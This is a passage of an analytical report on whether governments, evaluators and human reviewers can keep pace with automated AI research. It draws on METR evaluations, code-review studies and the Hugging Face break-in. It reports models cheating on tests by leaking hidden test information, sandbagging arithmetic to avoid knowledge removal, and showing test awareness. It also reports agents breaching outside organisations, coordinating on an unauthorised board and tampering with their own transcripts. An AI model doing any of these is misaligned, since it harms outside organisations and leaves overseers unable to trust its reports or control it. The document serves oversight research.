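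### The talks between the United States and China

Negotiations between governments have no legislative calendar, so their pace depends even more on whether the leaders want an agreement. The United States and China have started talks on AI twice. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks in November 2023 (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2023). Officials first met six months later in Geneva, where they exchanged views on technological risks and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector (24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* carries the Chinese account).

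Later in 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little more came of the cooperation until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In effect they were restarting the 2023 dialogue.

Four more months passed before the new dialogue met. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first session in September, during a round of trade talks in New York, CCTV News reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account with links to the state broadcaster, that time was very short and the two sides had left specific issues for November (*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

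At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

By 10 November Bessent could at least describe an agenda. He wanted exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, as well as the direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

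Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that having safeguards, at least minimal ones, was positive, but when a reporter asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

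It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 24 November, a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. The Taiwanese site behind UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th. If it did, the United States and China have held three sessions on AI in the three years since Biden and Xi first agreed to talk.

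An incident channel also depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Yuyuan Tantian adds that the channel would need a deadline for each notice and some consequence for failing to send one. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. Until domestic rules require reporting, the channel can carry only what companies choose to tell their governments, so the agreement's response time includes the time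 each country takes to pass those rules.

Channels of communication can also close. The US and Chinese militaries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air. Beijing suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The tension that led to the suspension was the kind in which accidents become dangerous, yet the agreement was ineffective for twenty months. The two militaries are now working on a new memorandum on accident prevention, but progress has been slow because officials within the US administration disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

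### What older treaties suggest

Rival governments have sometimes moved much faster. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on a direct line in June 1963, and the line was working by the end of August. This is encouraging for an AI incident channel, but the two governments had just come close to nuclear war. The line also only had to carry messages between two leaders, so nobody needed to define an incident or collect reports from private companies.

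Narrowing the scope of an agreement can make it much faster to reach. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban in October 1958 and spent almost five years on them, largely because they could not agree on inspections to detect underground explosions. In July 1963 they limited the ban to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and finished the text in less than two weeks. The treaty was in force by October, but it did not cover underground tests, which continued for decades.

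In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later. Most of that time went on research, argument about the evidence and national measures. Formal negotiations over binding limits began in December 1986 and took nine months, and the treaty entered into force in January 1989.

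None of these cases is a close match for AI. Chlorofluorocarbons had a handful of large producers, who could switch to substitutes, and both superpowers wanted an end to fallout. The United States and China each see AI as a strategic advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times, calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A government that doesn't want a rule will not adopt one however quickly its institutions can work, so some of what looks like a slow response to AI is disagreement about whether to respond at all.

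### When governments act quickly

Governments can act within days if they already have the legal power. On 30 January 2025, ten days after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was not written with chatbots in mind. The Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, and it began to apply in May 2018, more than six years later.

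Enforcement of the AI Act followed the same pattern. After five years of law-making, the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 and first used them that month to send requests for information.

US export controls can also change quickly, because the law exempts them from most of the usual public-comment procedure. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chip-maker Nvidia. As Lau and colleagues recount, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

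Commerce agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, so this was not really a response in under a month. Commerce had noticed the problem at least a year earlier, and it was probably the publicity that changed in November. AI research inside companies may not get this kind of publicity.

The White House Accord took about ten weeks, counted from OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It was quick because no legislature had to vote on it and companies joined voluntarily,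 but this also means nobody can enforce it in court. It could still matter if the auditors are independent and publish what they find.

Legislators are also trying to shorten the noticing stage. According to Lau and colleagues, a new cross-party AI caucus in the US House of Representatives plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out what happened and brief Congress. This might save weeks at the start of the process, but it would not give anyone the power to intervene. That would take a law such as the pending FRONTIER Act, which provides for emergency orders against dangerous models.

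These cases narrow premise 2 but don't refute it. An authority with an existing power, some staff and a clear case can respond in days or weeks. Creating a new power has taken one to five years in the AI cases so far, and most fast responses used a power created earlier for another purpose.

### What speed costs

Measures that a government adopts quickly are often easy to undo. In October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, Biden signed an executive order that used an existing defence law to make developers report their largest training runs to the government. The order needed no vote in Congress, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. The EU AI Act took far longer to pass, but changing its deadlines required the agreement of the European Parliament and the national governments.

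A hurried law can also last too long. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few members had time to study it. The National Security Agency later relied on one section of the act to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme the following month, almost fourteen years after the law passed. The programme was secret for much of that time, so more consultation and debate before the vote might not have prevented the abuse, but they would have given critics a chance to ask what the wording allowed.

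Consultation also lets the people a rule will affect object to it, and a rule made without them is easier to attack as illegitimate. Much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies that build it, so a government in a hurry will tend to take their advice. The White House Accord even made the companies it covers co-signatories. A slower process gives academics, smaller firms and civil-society groups time to check large developers' claims, although large developers can also afford more lobbyists for a process that lasts five years.

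The AI Act benefited somewhat from its slow passage. If the EU had adopted the Commission's proposal within a year, the law would have passed in spring 2022 with no rules for general-purpose models, a few months before ChatGPT made them the most important kind of AI. Legislators would then have had to amend it, and even the Omnibus, which mainly changed dates, took eight months.

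## Can outside evaluators keep up with the models?

An authority that already has the power to act still has to know when to use it. Legislators who prepare a measure in advance can give it a trigger, a measurable condition that brings the measure into force, such as a test score or a doubling in the speed of a company's research. If nobody can measure that condition reliably, the measure may take effect too late or when nothing has happened, and companies will have good grounds for disputing it.

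Developers run most of the tests themselves. Nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute provide outside checks, and METR's work is the most relevant to research automation.

### How an outside evaluation works

Evaluators first need tasks with clear instructions, a scoring program that recognises correct solutions, and no easy way to score points without doing the work. In January 2026 METR enlarged the task set it uses to measure time horizons from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Two fifths of the original tasks therefore needed correction, usually because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or shortcuts that a model could exploit.

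The evaluators then need to know how long each task takes a skilled person. The reliable way to find out is to hire people and time them, which gets expensive when a task takes days. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26, although tasks this long matter most for measuring the strongest models.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the models. Before releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR ten business days with the model, enough to run five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering.

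Evaluators run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory, and the choice of harness can greatly change the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score may be more relevant to research automation, because a developer will use its own models with the best tools it has.

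Developers also have a say in the final report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could edit the summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on it. METR discloses these conditions. It also notes that the Opus evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, which is what a regulator would most want to know. On its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its limited capacity can delay measurements or make it skip a model.

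### Tests that run out

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results on tasks of different lengths. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions gives the length of task that a model completes with probability p as

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the term in brackets is 1, so the formula gives h. At p = 0.8 the term is 1/4, so a model with a β of 1 has an 80% horizon one quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

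The curve can't be placed precisely unless the model fails some tasks. If it succeeds at nearly everything, h lies near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, and the estimate depends on a few results on those tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes already had a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The enlarged suite was meant to help, but METR's February 2026 progress report called it "now nearly saturated" only weeks after its release. By May the tracker described any reading above 16 hours as unreliable.

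The readings also depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR changed the tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. These are ordinary revisions in a young field, and METR published them itself, but a law that depended on a particular number would have to allow for them.

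FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, became too easy even faster. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, a score that Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* also cites, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in between Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections cannot plausibly account for the whole increase.

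New models also arrive faster than evaluators can study them in depth. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. That is long enough for ten business days of testing, but not for an eleven-week investigation such as the one METR has since carried out at Anthropic.

In a further METR update released on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks temporarily raise the ceiling on what evaluators can measure. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research,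 but people have to grade many of them, which makes evaluations slower and scores more subjective.

### Cheating and test awareness

A model can also get a high score without solving the task. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

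METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. If a law had set a trigger at 40 hours, the scoring method would have decided whether the model crossed it. Each method has a bias. Counting a cheated run as a failure is too strict if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success is too generous. Discarding the run can also skew the estimate, since models may cheat most on the tasks they cannot do.

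Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell if each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Newer models are probably better at this.

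Awareness of being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that suspects a test may act more carefully than it would in real use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal features linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

Models can also do badly on capability tests on purpose. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. Because cheating raises scores and deliberate failure lowers them, an evaluator who suspects both cannot tell whether a score is too high or too low. Access to the model's raw chain of thought helps if the model writes its intentions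 there.

### Models that outsiders do not see

All of this assumes that evaluators have a model to test, which they may not when a company deploys a model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal systems can differ from public ones. Some have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Internal systems may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. Staff can adjust them continually, so evaluators may have no fixed version to examine.

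Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, treated internal use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA) is a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the authorities receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems solely for scientific research are exempt | A detailed report when a model reaches the market; for internal systems mainly the company's general safety framework, plus serious incidents |
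| California, SB 53 | Yes, but important terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| US federal bill, AIREA | No enforcement until a company releases the system | Code, data and model weights on request |

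The EU exemption could matter a great deal for research automation, because a company might argue that it covers a system that only does AI research, though Kwon and Casper read the exemption as narrow. The two state laws cover internal use more explicitly, but the authorities get summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law provides for an independent check of those summaries. A quarter is also almost twice the median time that a leader stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

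The federal bill would give regulators the strongest powers of the four to obtain information, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Complaints, news reports and independent studies provide information about public models but not internal ones, so regulators would need an inquiry to get the information they need to start one. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before they test a drug on people.

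These rules give authorities some information about internal use, and incident reports may prove useful, but the rules don't close the gaps in reporting on research automation that Chan and colleagues identified. Besides better reporting, they suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test the most capable systems before internal use begins. A company that updates its internal systems every day would object to a test before each update, so such a rule would need to define a significant change. The EU's code of practice already has a similar concept, but lets the company judge which changes count.

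### What METR found inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic allowed a much closer look. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, as described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and figures on how much the company spent on running AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces much of what they reported. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better ones.)

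METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty. In August, by contrast, Epoch AI's public benchmarking had shown no recent speedup.

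Part of the difference is that Epoch AI can test only the models it has access to. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone fit a steady trend apart from one jump, but the unreleased ones do not. However, METR's estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and covers only that company, which was catching up with its rivals for part of the period. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup. METR's estimate is strong evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated and weaker evidence that AI is the cause.

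Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That is a reasonable concern, and publishing the evidence might even have made the race faster. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of data they cannot see, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

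The investigation also shows how hard it is to apply a trigger even with this much access. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Naam describes as AI doubling the company's pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but spoke for herself, thought the company had already crossed it. METR's plausible range, from 1.3 to 3, includes values both below and above a doubling.

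Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, which could let evaluators see internal models earlier and for longer. Mother Jones notes that this access remains at the company's discretion, so the evaluators are far less independent than bank examiners.

### Measures that do not run out

If AI speeds up research, it might speed up evaluation too. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may still help with more mechanical work, such as writing scoring programs or searching transcripts for cheating. Deciding what is worth measuring takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a research question, and models are still weak at it.

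Another option is to replace artificial tasks with the real ones that researchers generate every day. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often the company's agents completed its research tasks without help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%).

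AI systems can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in real work. Naam calculates that they complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the exact field might need only a tenth of that. Adjusting for this would still leave METR's estimates three or four times as long. Benchmarks probably favour neat tasks with checkable answers, so a regulator who relied on them would overestimate how much research AI can do unaided.

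Figures on spending and staff have no ceiling. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, up 62% from September, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how a company divides its computing power, how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, and how much of its research budget goes to capital instead of labour. They recommend combining several measures because none is reliable alone. A company could spend far more on agents without getting much more research done. Once a law attached consequences to a figure, companies would also have a reason to reclassify costs or staff.

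Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has also suggested companies publish how their models' perplexity has improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so that others can use it to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It changes smoothly and is harder to cheat on than a task, but it leaves out the later training that has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

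Companies hold nearly all of these figures, so the figures help with the measurement ceiling but not with access. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to track and publish them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would let governments collect the sensitive ones in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They suggest that outsiders begin by estimating staff numbers and computing power from public sources. These estimates will probably be rough, since existing estimates of how much computing power developers devote to research differ widely.

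## Can human supervisors keep up with AI research agents?

Even with better access, outside evaluators would see only a small part of what happens inside an AI company. Most of the checking falls to the company's own staff. The first half of premise 3 is that they cannot check research as fast as AI agents produce it. People do now seem to read agents' work less closely. It is much less clear that more errors get through as a result, partly because AI systems have started to do some of the checking too.

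### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing code for errors. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research needs, and the *oversight gap* is the difference between that demand and the oversight people achieve. *Oversight capacity* is people's ability to oversee the research, which depends on expertise, staff time and tools. A company can have plenty of capacity and still leave a gap, because checking takes money and time, or because people are negligent.

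Automation can push each of these in either direction:

| | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | More capable AI systems may make fewer errors than people | Agents produce more work to check, may make more errors or cheat, and may raise the stakes of each decision |
| Capacity | Staff have more time to check; agents leave detailed logs; AI may produce better checking tools | Companies may employ fewer researchers, and the results may be harder to follow |
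| Oversight achieved | Companies can watch agents constantly, which human staff would not accept for themselves | Staff may hand over tasks without supervising them, or grow careless under time pressure |

The framework does not predict which column's effects will be larger, so answering the question requires data. Ten of the 14 metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose are relevant to oversight, but only one measures the oversight gap directly. For that metric, a company would take a random set of AI outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, record what kind of review each one received, and later count the defects. It is also one of the hardest metrics to collect, because researchers can disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis, they may discover defects long after publication, and existing checks may catch human mistakes more reliably than AI ones.

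Another metric is a staged test of capacity, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its workflow and counts how often the usual checks catch the sabotage. The test does not show whether the system would sabotage research unprompted. An easier option is to list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Companies could also log real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, though the log would miss any attempts that went undetected.

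### What happened at one software company

The most detailed data on human review of code as output rises come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company that does not build frontier models. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that its engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

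The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. With their strictest controls, He and colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold rise to AI, but reviewers have to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it. The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which left each with about twice as much to review.

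The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

However, the usual signs of poor quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell too. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. So the company may have been reviewing more than it needed to. But reverts reveal only the faults that somebody notices, and people who read less code will probably notice fewer. He and colleagues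 accept that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and they claim only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

Mistakes in AI research might be harder to catch and fix than mistakes in business software. Users complain about a broken web page within hours, whereas a flaw in how a company trains a model can pass into the model itself. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that removing such a flaw may require retraining the model, and that the flaw may go undetected.

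### A worked example of review capacity

Suppose a company has 100 reviewers who each spend five hours a week on review, and a careful review takes an hour. They can check 500 changes a week, which is enough if the company produces 500. The table applies the growth that He and colleagues measured, and then a larger increase in output.

| Situation | Reviewers | Review hours a week | Changes a week | Share they can check carefully |
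| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 3.1 times the changes, 1.5 times the reviewers | 150 | 750 | 1,550 | 48% |
| The same, with longer changes that take longer to review | 150 | 750 | 1,550 | 28% |
| 10 times the original changes, at the original length | 150 | 750 | 5,000 | 15% |

The second row is close to what happened at the company, where the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell to a little over half its earlier level. The third row is included because the median pull request there grew from 35 lines to 61.

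In the second row, the company could restore full review if each reviewer spent about ten hours a week on it instead of five. In the last row, this would take 33 hours, most of a working week. A company might accept that if agents had taken over the rest of its engineers' work. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that staff may use the freed time to make models more capable, which would speed up progress and increase the demand for oversight again. Limited bandwidth is therefore partly a choice, though competition discourages companies from spending more staff time on review.

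Reviewers don't necessarily have to check everything either. If one change in a hundred is faulty, checking 230 random changes gives a 90% chance of finding at least one fault, however many changes the company produces. Reviewers can therefore use sampling to detect falling quality even at very high volumes, but it is a poor way to catch a rare and serious fault. If one change in 10,000 contains deliberate sabotage, reviewers would need to check about 23,000 for the same chance of finding one. In the example of five thousand changes a week, the 150 reviewers would need more than seven months to do that at one hour per change.

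### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in AI development itself, using 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026, and counted only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of each submission. They identified AI-written changes by the traces that coding tools leave, such as a signature in the change's description. By the end of the later period, 17% of pull requests had such traces. This is a minimum for the share written with AI, because many tools leave no trace.

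Another person reviewed about 78% of merged changes with no sign of AI in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. For AI-written changes, the share was 71% in June 2026, but the difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. Review coverage fell mainly for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes tripled to 15%. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, however, people still reviewed 44% of the accounts' changes in June 2026, so much of the drop comes from projects that joined the sample later.

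Written feedback declined most clearly. Human reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026 they left 1.8 on changes with no sign of AI and 1.4 on AI-written ones. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. However, their monthly counts imply that comments per reviewed change fell only from about 1.5 to 1.1, and that most of the decline per line came from changes getting longer. The line counts also include generated files and copied libraries, which few reviewers would read closely. Attention per line has probably fallen, but by less than comments per line.

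Other studies of open-source review partly conflict with this one. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that AI-written pull requests pass through review faster and with less discussion, and that only about a quarter of them, averaged across projects, involve anyone besides the author. It also finds that review coverage is improving, but warns that different defensible choices in the analysis can change the overall picture. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five coding agents studied attracted more comments than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code, and a study that found many AI-written pull requests receive no review. These results could be consistent if many AI-written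 changes get no independent review and the rest take more effort than human ones. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

### Inside the AI developers

These projects are all less automated than the companies at the centre of the argument, where AI writes most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as the company's model Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic treats this as an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process leaves the slower steps to limit the overall pace. As long as people review everything, the bottleneck slows research automation. The worry in premise 3 is that companies will remove it by reviewing less.

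There are signs that people are supervising AI agents less closely. Bodkin and colleagues cite a July 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He wrote that Anthropic had reached the third step on his scale of AI adoption, at which people step in only for exceptions, and was pushing toward the fourth, at which "hundreds to thousands of agents run" and Claude starts most of them. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who wrote that as recently as "1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code", but that staff now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced.

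These are remarks by individuals, and other staff may work more carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how often people intervene in an agent's work, which shows that supervision has not stopped. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that these figures do not distinguish a person who has read the code from one who has only seen that the result was wrong. The figures therefore leave open whether the remaining supervisors still understand the work.

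### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI took a week after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face ended to discover that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found its agents' probable role on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage (both August 2026).

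On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, published reports on the incident. According to Fortune, they found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on the intelligence explosion, add that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, the records a supervisor would use to find out what had happened.

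One person reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would need almost 15 working weeks, so nobody could have read the whole exchange as it happened. But noticing that the board existed would have been enough for a supervisor to raise the alarm. In the terms of Chan, Padarath and colleagues, the incident shows a large gap in the oversight that OpenAI achieved, and is weaker evidence about its capacity for oversight. Because this was a cybersecurity test, OpenAI may also have monitored these agents differently from the agents that build its models.

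Another developer, Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure date does not show how long Anthropic took to notice, since it may have found the breaches earlier. Still, both developers are among the best-resourced, and neither stopped its agents before they reached outside organisations.

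### Can AI supervise AI?

The main reply to premise 3 is that AI systems can do the supervising. This already happens at the company He and colleagues studied, where AI reviews more pull requests than people do. An AI reviewer can read every line and every log and work through the night. A company can also add reviewers as fast as it adds agents, so automation would raise the capacity for supervision along with the demand for it.

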